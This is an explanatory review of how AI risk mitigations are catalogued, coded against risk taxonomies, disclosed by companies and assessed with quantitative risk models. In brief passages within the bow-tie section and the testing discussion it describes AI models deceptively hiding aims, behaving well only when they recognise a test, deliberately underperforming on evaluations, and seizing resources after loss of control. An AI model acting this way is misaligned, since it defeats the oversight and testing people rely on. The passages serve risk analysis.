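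- Bengio and colleagues define it as a systematic process of identifying, evaluating, mitigating and monitoring risks.
- Campos and colleagues include deciding how much risk is tolerable, choosing indicators to measure it, and setting rules about who has authority.
- NIST has four functions, one of which is to cultivate a culture of risk management.
- Gipiškis and colleagues define a risk management measure as one designed to lower risk, alone or in combination with others.

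A company that adopts a single output filter has a risk management measure, as Gipiškis and colleagues use the term. It would still be far from the process Campos and colleagues describe, because it may never have decided how much risk it accepts.

The entries under this heading vary just as much. In one, from the EU's draft code, a developer assesses whether its own safety framework is adequate. Another is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method for finding hazards in how the parts of a system interact. In a third, from NIST, an organisation that buys generative AI updates its checks on suppliers to avoid bad products.

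Experts had trouble with the term as well. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, 13 of 51 respondents (25.5%) answered "I don't know" to the statement that companies should implement an enterprise risk management framework, the highest rate for any of the 50 practices, even though the statement gave NIST's framework as an example. Schuett and colleagues concluded that many respondents did not know what enterprise risk management is.

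Saeri and colleagues see two dangers in this. An organisation could claim to practise risk management by doing almost anything that identifies or reduces a risk, and organisations with conflicting definitions will find it harder to work together. The researchers accept that their own subcategory has the same fault, since it overlaps with safety decision frameworks, risk disclosure and monitoring. They considered separating risk assessment from the steps that reduce risks.

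Testing and auditing has a similar problem. It includes red teaming, internal and external audits, standard tests of a model's abilities, and rewards for finding bugs. It could be divided by stage, by who does the testing, or by what they test. Together, the two subcategories contain almost a third of the database, and according to the paper, both need redrawing.

### Red teaming in two documents

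The paper has less evidence about red teaming than about risk management. Saeri and colleagues mostly rely on a 2024 paper by Feffer and colleagues, who found that the term covers many methods and that there is little agreement on who should do red teaming. But the two largest sources in the database show the problem. The table below summarises each document, except in the last two rows, which apply the definitions in the two MIT taxonomies and do not reproduce the team's own coding.

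| | NIST | UK government |
|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Members of the public, specialists, both together, or people working with an AI system | Companies that develop the most capable models, with some role for outside testers |
| What they do | Probe a system for flaws, such as inaccurate, harmful or discriminatory outputs | Look at a system as an adversary would, to learn how to compromise or misuse it |
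| When | Mainly before release | During and after training, after later adjustments to the model, and after release |
| What happens with the results | Further analysis, then decisions about design, approval, maintenance or withdrawal | Risk assessment, then decisions about training, security and release |
| Mitigation subcategory | Testing & auditing | Testing & auditing |
| Closest risk domains | Discrimination & toxicity; Misinformation | Malicious actors & misuse; Privacy & security |

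Both descriptions rightly go into the same subcategory, because the taxonomy gives red teaming as an example of testing and auditing, but they address different risks. NIST treats red teaming as a form of structured public feedback, alongside focus groups and field tests. It wants ordinary users to bring their own experience, and adds that this works better with large groups. A few thousand people asking everyday questions may well find that a chatbot gives worse medical advice in one dialect than another, which an expert trying to steal the model's weights has no reason to look for.

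The UK government contrasts red teaming with model evaluations, which it says should produce numbers that others can easily reproduce. It lists bias among the things to evaluate but describes red teaming in terms of adversaries. Linking "red teaming" to discrimination would therefore be sound for red teaming as NIST describes it, but doubtful as the UK government does.

NIST doesn't use the term "red-teaming" consistently either. One action in the profile asks for red-teaming against attacks, including malicious code, phishing and poisoned training data, which is close to the UK government's definition. Another uses prompts with little context to see what a model assumes about people described only as "leader" or "bad guys". A third, under the heading of privacy, tests for leaks of personal and confidential information. It is tagged for intellectual property, information integrity and the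 relations between people and AI systems, but not for data privacy, so someone searching for privacy mitigations by tag would miss it.

For each of these actions, a useful record would need to include who carries it out, what it targets and how the results are used, as well as its name. If those details are missing, people can agree on a term without noticing that they disagree about what to do. Schuett and colleagues surveyed 51 experts, and 50 agreed that companies should practise red teaming, 42 of them strongly. Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract wording of their statements had raised agreement across the survey.

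### Links to risks

The database does not map mitigations to risks, although the title *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* suggests that it does and some secondary descriptions say so. Saeri and colleagues did not record which risks each mitigation addresses, and their taxonomy sorts mitigations by type of action. The column on pairing with risks describes each document as a whole, so it shows that NIST's profile has explicit links but not which risks any one action is linked to. Saeri and colleagues call mapping mitigations to risks "a critical next step".

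The project's website fits this reading, since the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* describes links from each mitigation to its source, supporting evidence and the taxonomy, but mentions none to risks. The supporting evidence probably shows only that the source proposed the mitigation, because Saeri and colleagues state that they did not evaluate how effective the mitigations are, what they cost or how they affect one another.

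Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues cite the MIT team's call for a systematic mapping as a reason for their own work in *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026). They object that the taxonomy rests only on published literature, so they extend it with responses to real incidents.

The seven documents that explicitly pair mitigations with risks supplied 539 of the 831 entries, or 65%. Saeri and colleagues nevertheless write that many of the mitigations do not specify which risks they address. This is possible because a document may pair only some of its mitigations with risks. The seven also include the catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues, even though it leaves most pairings to the reader.

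A few of the original links between mitigations and risks could have been used unchanged. One mitigation the paper gives as an example, from the Unified Control Framework, is a system for checking that a model is aligned. Eisenberg and colleagues pair it with "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", which is word for word one of the 24 subdomains in the MIT AI Risk Repository. NIST's tags would have needed converting, but they would have given a starting point for the largest block of entries. The team copied only names and descriptions, so anyone who wants the original links has to return to the source documents.

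In August 2025 the team announced a public set of slides with excerpts and diagrams from all 13 documents (Lloyd George, 2025, *Explore the Frameworks in the AI Risk Mitigation Database*). By then a systematic review was under way to replace the quick scan, and it led to the catalogue of 2,206 mitigations that appeared in November 2026.

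## Laws and company reports coded against the same list of risks, from October 2025

The catalogues described so far start from documents that propose something. Researchers also look for gaps by checking which AI risks existing laws, company policies and annual reports mention, using the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository as a checklist. If hardly any law or company mentions a risk, probably few people have a duty to reduce it, and few companies tell the public that they try. Frequent mentions don't show that many people have such a duty, because a bill can name a risk in its opening paragraphs and then require nothing.

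Three projects in 2025 and 2026 coded documents against the same list of AI risks. One covered laws and standards, one covered a single developer's safety policy, and one covered the public documents of 200 companies. Alexander Saeri, lead author of the 831-entry catalogue, worked on all three. Where their findings agree, it is partly because they shared a list and a method.

### Laws and standards in AGORA

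AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, is a collection of laws, regulations, standards and similar documents about AI. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, maintains it. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, reports that the archive held several hundred documents when it opened in July 2024. AGORA has its own taxonomy, with categories including harms, governance strategies and incentives for compliance.

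In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) piloted the use of a language model to code this archive against the MIT list of risks. Coding 950 documents against 24 subdomains takes 22,800 judgements, a large workload for human readers. The team had five models and six human reviewers code the same six documents, compared the results and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then coded more than 950 documents by risk, by the actors they concern and by the economic sector they target.

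The test is small, with six documents and 144 judgements about risk. If none of the documents discusses a subdomain, such as AI welfare, the test can show whether a model correctly leaves it blank but not whether the model would recognise a passage about it.

According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a summary of the pilot, the most covered subdomains were governance failure, security vulnerabilities in AI systems and lack of transparency. The least covered were AI welfare, multi-agent risks (harm from several AI systems interacting) and the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort. Public administration, scientific research and national security were the most covered sectors, and hospitality, the arts and real estate were the least covered.

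In April 2026 the team extended the work to more than 1,000 documents. It also began recording each document's legislative status, the stages of an AI system's life it applies to, and the kinds of system it covers, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). The Substack writer learnbydoingwithsteven, in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, reports that the team also replaced a five-point scale with a three-point one (no, minimal or good coverage) and rewrote the prompts because the model had been overconfident in its scores. A coarser scale makes coding more consistent because it has fewer borderlines, but it can no longer separate a law that deals with a risk thoroughly from one that deals with it fairly well.

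The MIT AI Risk Initiative's new ranking looks much like the old one. The five most covered subdomains are AI system security, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. The five least covered are AI welfare, multi-agent risks, economic and cultural devaluation, power centralisation, and environmental harm.

The high rank of governance failure is probably an error. The Repository defines this risk as regulation and oversight that fail to keep pace with AI. A law that sets up an oversight board is an act of governance, but the model may code it as covering governance failure because words like "oversight" and "compliance" appear throughout. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, an earlier version of the results, reported that the model did not understand the category well enough for its ranking to be usable. The current version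 still lists it second, with a more general warning that the model finds too much coverage wherever governance language appears. The earlier version also gave environmental harm the number 3.2, which belongs to the loss of a shared reality through personalised misinformation.

The Initiative has also become more careful about interpreting the pattern. It first suggested that legislators were willing to devote attention and resources to model safety rather than to "human centered risks". It now suggests that some topics are more mature in policy debate, have technical or legal frameworks ready to use, or fit existing legal concepts better. The second explanation is easier to defend, because legislators can build on decades of privacy law to protect personal data but have nothing comparable for collusion between AI agents.

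Most documents in the archive are US proposals, mainly federal, and may never become law. A well covered subdomain may therefore have many bills but few binding rules, so finding out what companies must do requires filtering the results for enacted documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, which uses a copy of AGORA from 23 March 2026, presents its results as indicative because the model's coding is still being systematically validated.

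*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (2026), a much smaller exercise by a single author, scored 21 governance instruments against a different list of 29 risks and found a similar weak spot. The average score was 0.64 out of 3. Economic and systemic risks scored lowest at 0.30, just below human and societal risks at 0.35. Alignment and control scored highest at 1.04, whereas the matching subdomain is not among the five most covered in AGORA. The two results can both be right, because the author chose 21 prominent instruments and AGORA includes everything within its scope. The low score for economic risks is more interesting because coverage of them is weak in both.

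### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Coding a document by topic shows which risks it mentions, but not how strongly it binds anyone. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) tried to record both for one document. They read the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for finding and handling capabilities that could cause severe harm. The policy defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

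The researchers coded topics by matching the framework's priorities to the 24 subdomains. They coded strength with a model from affordance theory, which studies what an object makes possible and for whom. In this model, an object can request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action, and only demands and refusals are impossible to get around. For example, a speed bump requests that drivers slow down, since they can ignore it and put up with the jolt, while a locked gate refuses to let them through.

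OpenAI's framework prioritizes three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI chose them because it considered the harms plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Coggins and colleagues placed these capabilities in three subdomains: weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and governance failure. Three more subdomains (misalignment, lack of robustness and competitive dynamics) get some research but no systematic evaluation. The framework allows evaluation of the remaining 18 only in the sense that it does not prohibit it.

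The framework covers even the priority subdomains only partly. The "Weapons and cyberattacks" subdomain, for example, includes lethal autonomous weapons and high-yield explosives, but the framework does not require tests for either. The finding that it leaves out 21 of 24 subdomains therefore understates its gaps. But the finding would overstate the gaps in OpenAI's safety work as a whole, because OpenAI presents the framework as one part of that work and limits it to severe harm. Discrimination falls outside that limit, so its absence does not show that OpenAI does nothing about it.

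The claim that the framework guarantees no mitigation is based on who makes the decisions. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints its members, decides what resources the work gets, and can approve or reject its recommendations. The chief executive can also make decisions without the group. A board committee oversees these decisions, and Coggins and colleagues code this oversight as a request for accountability. They also conclude that the framework allows OpenAI to release more dangerous systems, especially if other developers do so first. This is close to the Repository's definition of competitive dynamics, a risk for which the same framework requests research.

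Some of this argument is weaker than the rest. Coggins and colleagues point out that the framework is materially only a PDF file, but so is every voluntary policy, and by that standard none of them could demand anything. The clauses on the chief executive's powers are better evidence, because OpenAI could have written them differently. The paper also finds that the framework encourages the release of systems with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm. That finding relies on a passage in which OpenAI drops the labels "low" and "medium" because they had played no part in its operations. In the model's vocabulary, "allows" seems fairer than "encourages" here.

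Each mark in a table of risks and mitigations needs to show how binding the mitigation is. If the coder records only the topic, a safety test that the law requires gets the same mark as one that a company may skip.

### What 200 large companies acknowledge

Most companies that use AI do not publish a safety framework, but nearly all large ones publish reports of some kind. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examines which of the 24 risks the world's largest companies acknowledge in public. The sample consists of the 100 largest listed companies by market value on 15 December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000.

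The team searched each company's website in January and February 2026, fetched its latest annual report, and used language model agents to look for anything the search had missed. A model screened 13,999 results and a person decided which to keep, which left 539 documents. In June 2026 the team emailed 178 of the companies to invite corrections, and 16 replied.

A program then searched the documents for 165 terms, from "AI" to "voice clon", and extracted 7,085 passages. GPT-5.2 decided for each passage whether the company recognised the existence or relevance of an AI risk, and if so, which of the 24. A person then reviewed the evidence for each company and each risk and made the final decision. The standard for acknowledging a risk was low. For example, the team counted L'Oréal's code of ethics as acknowledging overreliance because it promises not to over-rely on algorithmic decisions without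 safeguards.

Among the largest 100 companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. The estimate for the largest 1,000 is 62% (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%). The team counted each of the top 100 once and each of the 100 sampled companies nine times, because the sample represents the other 900. The estimate implies that about 35 of the sampled companies acknowledged a risk. Companies in the top 100 acknowledged 2.9 risks on average.

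The weighting produces odd figures for the rarest risks. Competitive dynamics is at 0% for the top 100 and 0.9% for the top 1,000. The 0.9% comes from one sampled company, the publisher Wolters Kluwer, counted nine times. Its acknowledgement is a remark in an e-book that some vendors may cut corners to stay competitive.

The table shows the company figures alongside results from the two other projects for 15 of the 24 subdomains. "Most" and "least" mark subdomains that are among the five most or five least covered in AGORA.

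| Subdomain | AGORA | OpenAI's framework of April 2025 | Acknowledged by the largest 100 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | In between | Allows evaluation | 41% |
| Weapons & cyberattacks | In between | Requests some evaluation | 35% |
| Loss of privacy | Most | Allows evaluation | 26% |
| Devaluation of human creativity | Least | Allows evaluation | 25% |
| Transparency & interpretability | Most | Allows evaluation | 19% |
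| Capability & robustness | Most | Requests some research | 18% |
| Environmental harm | Least | Allows evaluation | 16% |
| AI security vulnerabilities | Most | Allows evaluation | 15% |
| Governance failure | Most (unreliable) | Requests some evaluation | 7% |
| Dangerous capabilities | In between | Requests some evaluation | 4% |
| AI misalignment | In between | Requests some research | 2% |
| Multi-agent risks | Least | Allows evaluation | 1% |
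| Competitive dynamics | In between | Requests some research | 0% |
| Power centralisation | Least | Allows evaluation | 0% |
| AI welfare | Least | Allows evaluation | 0% |

Multi-agent risks, power centralisation and AI welfare get little coverage in every column. This is stronger evidence that they are neglected than any one project could give, although the projects' use of the same list of risks limits how much stronger it is.

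The devaluation of human creativity is among the least covered subdomains in AGORA but the fifth most acknowledged by companies. The passages that Saeri and colleagues quote explain much of the difference. Disney writes that copyright protection for works made with generative AI is uncertain. Qualcomm warns that using AI in development could cost it intellectual property rights. Apple mentions the use of copyrighted material in training. These concerns are mostly about each company's own legal position, while the subdomain is defined as AI destabilising economies and cultures that depend on human work. The 25% recorded for the subdomain therefore does not mean that a quarter of the largest companies worry about artists and writers. Some do, such as the Japanese trading company Itochu, which writes about AI imitating voice actors without permission.

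This fits an explanation the team offers for the whole pattern, that companies report risks to their own finances and neglect risks that harm everyone else. Fraud and cyberattacks harm the company itself. Power centralisation would give the firms that control advanced AI too much influence, and these firms have little reason to say so in their annual reports.

The number of risks companies acknowledged varied widely by sector. The 18 companies in the information sector acknowledged an average of 7.1 risks each, while the 25 in a mixed group of mining, farming, construction and other manufacturing acknowledged 0.6. Companies were somewhat more likely to acknowledge risks to which experts judged their sector vulnerable. The experts' view of how severe a risk was made no clear difference to whether companies acknowledged it.

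Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged the risk of discrimination and two, Alphabet and IBM, acknowledged the risk of misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against human goals or values. These counts probably understate how much developers say about AI risks. The sample covers only listed companies, so it omits OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The team also left out model cards, in which developers describe the risks of particular models, because they cover single systems rather than the whole company.

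The study can't show what companies do internally. A bank may manage AI fraud carefully and never write about it, while another company may write about it and do nothing. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this limit and argue that it is part of the problem, because an outsider cannot tell the two companies apart.

### How often coders agree

All these numbers depend on coding decisions, and *Unmitigated?* is unusual in publishing how well its coders agreed. People independently coded a random sample of 500 passages, and the team compared their coding with each other's and with the model's.

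For the question of whether a passage acknowledges any risk, they used Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each mark half of 100 passages as containing a risk, and they give the same answer on 80. Two people marking half the passages at random would agree on about 50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

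Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and a human, depending on the pair, and 0.43 to 0.72 between two humans. So the model agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with one another, though the ranges overlap. This is a good reason to use a model for the coding, but it does not show that the model's codes are correct, since a model and two people can misread the same vague sentence in the same way.

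Coders could choose several labels for the risks a passage acknowledges, so the team measured agreement with Jaccard similarity. This is the number of labels both coders chose divided by the number at least one of them chose. One passage, from Intel, includes a warning that people can manipulate language models to spread misinformation and phishing emails. In the study's coding, its labels are discrimination and fraud. A second coder could reasonably choose both of these and disinformation, and the similarity would then be 2/3, or 0.67.

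The average was 0.51 to 0.76 between the model and a human, and 0.48 to 0.64 between humans. The value is 0.5 when one coder chooses a single label and the other chooses that label plus one more. So people who agree that a company has acknowledged a risk often disagree about which risk it is.

The headline figures are still fairly reliable, because whether a company acknowledges any risk depends on the easier question and a person checked the result. A gap in one subdomain is less certain, and small differences between subdomains are not meaningful. Another set of coders could easily reverse the order of the 16% for environmental harm and the 15% for AI security, but not that of the 41% for discrimination and the 0% for power centralisation.

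The gaps are the rare categories, which are the hardest to check. Suppose two coders each find five passages about power centralisation among 100, and only two of them match. They agree on 94 of the 100, but chance alone would give 90.5, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.37. The team reports agreement for all risks together, so its figures are little help in judging any rare one. The reviewer who made the final decisions also worked from the model's classifications, which made it easier to remove a wrong label than to find a passage the model had missed. The true figure for the rarest risks may therefore be slightly above zero, but it is unlikely to be large, since any passage containing the word "AI" went to the model.

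The same caution applies even more to the AGORA results, because no person checked each document, and to the 831-entry catalogue, because its compilers did not report agreement.

### Mitigations with no risk attached

The team had also planned to link each company's mitigations to the risks they address. It coded the same passages for mitigations and found that 71 of the largest 100 companies reported at least one, compared with an estimated 39% of the largest 1,000. Only 68 of the largest 100 acknowledged a risk, so at least three reported a mitigation without acknowledging any risk.

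The links between risks and mitigations never appeared, because companies rarely gave enough detail to show which risk a mitigation was for and because the coders disagreed about which mitigation a passage reported. The coders agreed well enough on whether a passage reported any mitigation, with a kappa of 0.56 to 0.84 between humans. Kappa for which mitigation it was fell to between 0.24 and 0.42 for two humans and between 0.25 and 0.48 for the model and a human.

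Saeri and colleagues blame the vague reports and their own taxonomy, an unreleased draft that they have since revised heavily. Both probably mattered. A framework written as a list of actions is easier to code than a sentence in an annual report, so agreement on the 831 mitigations may have been higher. Still, the result shows that two careful people can read the same passage, agree that it describes a mitigation, and put it in different categories. Each link depends on the correct category for both the mitigation and the risk, so an error in either makes the link wrong.

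### What companies would have to report

Saeri and colleagues conclude that companies should state which AI risks they face and which mitigation addresses each one. They propose three tiers of reporting instead of requiring every company to report on all 24 risks. Every large company would report on a small common core of risks, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks. A company would add the risks its sector is vulnerable to, and then those it is responsible for because of its role with AI. A large bank that deploys AI would report on cyberattacks because of its size, on fraud because it is a bank, and on multi-agent risks because it deploys AI.

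They take the idea from climate reporting, where voluntary and inconsistent disclosures led to a common framework in 2017 and later to legal requirements. When the United Kingdom made listed companies report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers, according to a 2021 study that the team cites. AI risks have no common unit like tonnes of emissions, so investors may find it harder to notice when a company is doing badly.

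The reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process is the closest thing to a common framework for AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development launched it in February 2025 to monitor how companies apply a code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies. Reporting is voluntary and nobody verifies the answers. In the first round, 24 organisations submitted reports, which reviewers writing for the Brookings Institution found high-level, inconsistent in scope and hard to compare.

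A second version followed in May 2026. It replaces open questions with structured ones, has separate questions for model developers, application providers and deployers, and covers AI agents and systemic risks. Saeri and colleagues call this an improvement but object that it still has no questions about which risks an organisation is exposed to or which mitigation addresses which risk. A company could complete the report without naming any AI risk it faces, and its answers would then be of little use for filling in a table of risks and mitigations.

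ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires an organisation to list every control in the standard and justify in writing why it includes or excludes each one. Saeri and colleagues suggest that companies report against a fixed list like this one and add the risk that each control addresses. Companies would then judge what their own controls are for. They know more about this than a coder reading their annual reports, but they also have an interest in looking well protected.

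Companies may reply that such reports would help attackers. The team answers that a company can acknowledge a risk without describing its defences, and notes that American public companies must already publicly describe how they manage cybersecurity risk. This answer works well for acknowledging risks but less well for linking them to mitigations, because a list of which mitigation guards against which attack also shows which attacks have only one mitigation, or none. The team wants confidential channels to regulators alongside public reports, and the detailed links for security risks may have to go through those channels.

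## Why a link between a mitigation and a risk does not show that the risk falls

If every large company stated which mitigation it uses against each AI risk, readers would learn what each mitigation is for, but not how much it reduces the risk. Engineers who assess nuclear plants and aircraft work out that reduction with a risk model, which is an explicit account of the steps from a cause to a harm, with estimates of how likely each step is.

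*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) names the MIT mitigation taxonomy and the catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues as places to find mitigations, but points out that risk management standards also require organisations to consider how well each mitigation works in operation and how it might fail. In older industries, practitioners know this from years of use. Many AI mitigations are too new for that, and some have no long record of use in real conditions. Peter Slattery, who led the work on the MIT AI Risk Repository, co-wrote the paper, so the criticism comes partly from people who build catalogues.

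### What a risk model contains

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modelling into two parts. Scenario building lays out a chain of events from a hazard, such as a model that can write malicious software, to a concrete harm, such as a hospital losing its records. Risk estimation then puts a likelihood on the steps and a severity on the outcome. Estimates made without scenarios leave out whole pathways, and people need the estimates to justify blocking one pathway before another.

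A model's score on a test of its abilities is only one input to this work. It measures the hazard but doesn't cover who would exploit it, against whom, or what defences they would meet.

Several of the same researchers, from the French non-profit organisation SaferAI, turned the idea into a calculation. For deliberate misuse, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply four factors:

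yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $500,000, so the yearly harm is $10 million. Identity checks on customers might reduce the number of groups, and usage limits might reduce the number of attempts each group makes. Training a model to refuse requests for malicious code might lower the success rate, and good backups might reduce the damage from each success. A mitigation that halves any one of these factors halves the total, as long as the other three stay the same.

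A mitigation may change how many attackers try and how they attack. Murray and colleagues say that more attackers could be expected to try when attempts succeed more often, and acknowledge that their model leaves this out. A mitigation that lowers the success rate may therefore also deter some groups, in which case the risk would fall further than their model predicts. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a phishing detector, where an attacker whose first 100 messages fail will write the 101st differently, so a success rate measured early on makes the detector look more effective than it will be.

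The chance that an attempt succeeds usually depends on several steps. If the attacker needs every step, the model multiplies their probabilities. If either of two independent routes is enough, it uses the second formula:

both steps needed: p₁ × p₂

either route enough: 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that phishing gets an attacker into a network 30% of the time, a software flaw does 40% of the time, and the attacker tries both. The chance of getting in is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6, or 58%. Staff training that halves phishing's success rate lowers the chance to 1 − 0.85 × 0.6, or 49%, so the risk falls by about 16%. If phishing were the only way in, the same training would halve the risk. A catalogue records the same link between staff training and cyberattacks in both cases.

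### The bow-tie diagram

Safety engineers often draw a risk model as a bow-tie. The knot in the middle is the event they want to avoid. Causes go on the left, with preventive barriers between them and the event. Consequences go on the right, with mitigative barriers that limit the damage once the event has happened.

The left half of a bow-tie diagram is a fault tree, which analysts build by working backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The right half is an event tree, which branches forwards from the event according to whether each barrier holds. Catalogues of mitigations include barriers from both halves, usually without labels showing which half each belongs to.

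Touzet and colleagues sketch a bow-tie for losing control of an AI agent, a system that takes actions with little supervision:

| Causes | Preventive barriers | Central event | Mitigative barriers | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected new capabilities; rapid self-improvement; deceptive alignment | Red teaming; limits on computing power; interpretability tools | People lose effective control over a powerful AI agent | International shutdown protocols; human oversight; a prepared incident response | The agent pursues its own goals; it acquires resources; global catastrophe |

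Deceptive alignment means that a model behaves as its developers want during training while it has other aims. Interpretability tools help researchers examine what happens inside a model.

A catalogue would turn this sketch into six links to one risk. But the sketch does not show which cause each barrier blocks. Limits on computing power could slow a system that is improving itself. They would do little about a model that already has hidden aims. Red teaming might also miss such a model, because the model would behave well whenever it recognised a test. The three barriers on the left could therefore leave one of the three causes blocked only by interpretability tools, which are still immature. Finding such gaps requires drawing each barrier on the line it blocks.

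The right-hand side of the diagram lists human oversight among the barriers that should work after people have lost effective control. Unless the loss is only partial, however, it removes this barrier. A coder could reasonably link human oversight to this risk, but the diagram shows why oversight might help little once control is lost.

### A cause that many risks share

Some mitigations, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, act on a cause that leads to several harms. A thief could retrain a stolen model to drop its safeguards and then use it for cyberattacks, fraud or help with a biological weapon.

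Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance each year that somebody steals the weights. Each of the three harms has a 20% chance of happening in a year with a theft and a 1% chance in a year without one. The yearly probability of each harm is then 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 2.9%. Better security that halves the chance of theft lowers this to 1.95%, a fall of about a third.

A single failure of the security measure would remove the defence in all three rows, although a table of risks and mitigations would make it look like a separate defence in each.

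A shared cause also makes the harms more likely to occur together. If the three harms in the example were unrelated, the chance of all three in the same year would be 2.9% cubed, or about 1 in 41,000. Because a theft makes each of them more likely, the chance is about 1 in 1,250, even if nothing else connects them.

For this reason, Touzet and colleagues reject methods that add up the failure probabilities of separate parts. They recommend Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each node is an event and each arrow shows that one event changes the probability of another. The theft would be one node with three arrows leaving it. When analysts know that two events vary together but not why, they can use a copula, a function that keeps each event's own probability and describes separately how the events vary together. Murray and colleagues use shared nodes in their cyberattack models and leave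 out copulas to keep the models simple.

Conversely, when two entries in a risk catalogue describe the same danger, a mitigation linked to both looks twice as useful as it is. A model of all the risks together would show the overlap, but nobody can build one yet. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, says that current methods cannot handle the number of variables and interactions such a model would need. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI is an author of this paper and of the other three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent papers would be.

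Murray and colleagues base their estimates on tests of what AI models can do. If the testers do not try hard enough, or a model deliberately underperforms, every estimate that uses the results is too low. Murray and colleagues expect that the chance of this would matter more than any other number in a fuller risk model. Better testing methods would therefore improve every row of the table, although a coder might not link them to any particular harm.

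### Tests and reports need someone to act on them

Testing can reveal a fault but does not fix it. Ziosi and colleagues make a similar point about monitoring AI systems, which they say mainly detects and reports problems, so its value depends on whether a person or an automatic process then intervenes. They also note that, in safety risk management, documentation does not reduce risk directly. The risk falls when somebody uses the information to retrain a model, restrict access or delay a release.

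Suppose a test before release detects 70% of a model's faults. The company acts on half of what the test finds, and when it acts, the repair removes 80% of the harm. If the faults are equally harmful, the reduction in risk is:

0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.28, or 28%

These figures are invented, but they show which improvements would reduce the risk more. A better test that detected 90% of the faults would raise the reduction to 36%. Keeping the old test and acting on 90% of its findings would raise it to about 50%. If the company ignored the findings, the reduction would be zero, however good the test was. A table that matches risks with mitigations would show the same link in all four cases.

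Counting links can count the same defence twice. A catalogue may list testing and retraining as two mitigations and link both to the same risk. But testing achieves nothing without retraining, and without testing, developers may not know what the retraining should correct, so the two links represent two parts of one defence.

Many of the 831 mitigations in the catalogue produce information. Testing and auditing, post-deployment monitoring, and transparency and accountability together make up 42% of the entries. Somewhat fewer reduce risk only if someone else responds to the information, because transparency and accountability includes appeals for users, and some tests come with a rule that stops a release. The mitigations that depend on a response are still a large part of the catalogue, and linking them to a risk does not record that response.

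The second action may not reliably follow. Ziosi and colleagues cite research in which only a small fraction of reported AI incidents led to a response or correction that outsiders could see. Companies may repair some faults quietly, so the true fraction is probably higher. They also cite a study in which developers filled in the model card sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. A buyer who wanted to act on a model's known weaknesses would often find that part of the card empty. Some audits that companies call external let the developer choose and pay the assessor, set the scope and perhaps block the publication of bad results.

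In the other direction, the 28% leaves out any effect on people's behaviour beforehand. Developers who expect an outside test may take more care, and a company may learn from another's published failure. A risk model can include these effects only if somebody estimates them, which is harder than estimating a test's detection rate.

### Two mitigations that stop the same cases

Suppose, using invented figures, that two mitigations work at the same step of an attack. Of 100 attempts that would otherwise get past that step, mitigation A alone would stop 50 and mitigation B alone would stop 60. If both are used, the total stopped depends on how much those two groups of attempts overlap.

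| Overlap | Stopped only by A | Stopped only by B | Stopped by both | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B work independently | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| B stops everything that A stops | 0 | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| As little overlap as possible | 40 | 50 | 10 | 0 |

A catalogue lists two mitigations for a risk in the same way however much they overlap, but the overlap affects how much risk remains. Suppose mitigation A alone would stop 50% of cases and mitigation B alone would stop 60%. If they are independent, 20% of the original risk remains. If A stops only cases that B also stops, 40% remains and A adds nothing. If each stops the cases the other misses, they could in theory stop everything.

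Safeguards built in similar ways will probably overlap heavily. For example, developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests and may also run a second model that screens what users type. Ziosi and colleagues report that language models tend to be less safe in languages with little written material online. If the screening model learned from similar text, it will probably be weak in the same languages. An attacker who looks for gaps will also end up using the requests that pass both safeguards, so the overlap tends to get worse with time. Screening orders for synthetic DNA works the same way whatever language the customer used to question a chatbot, so pairing it with a model's refusals should come closer to the bottom row.

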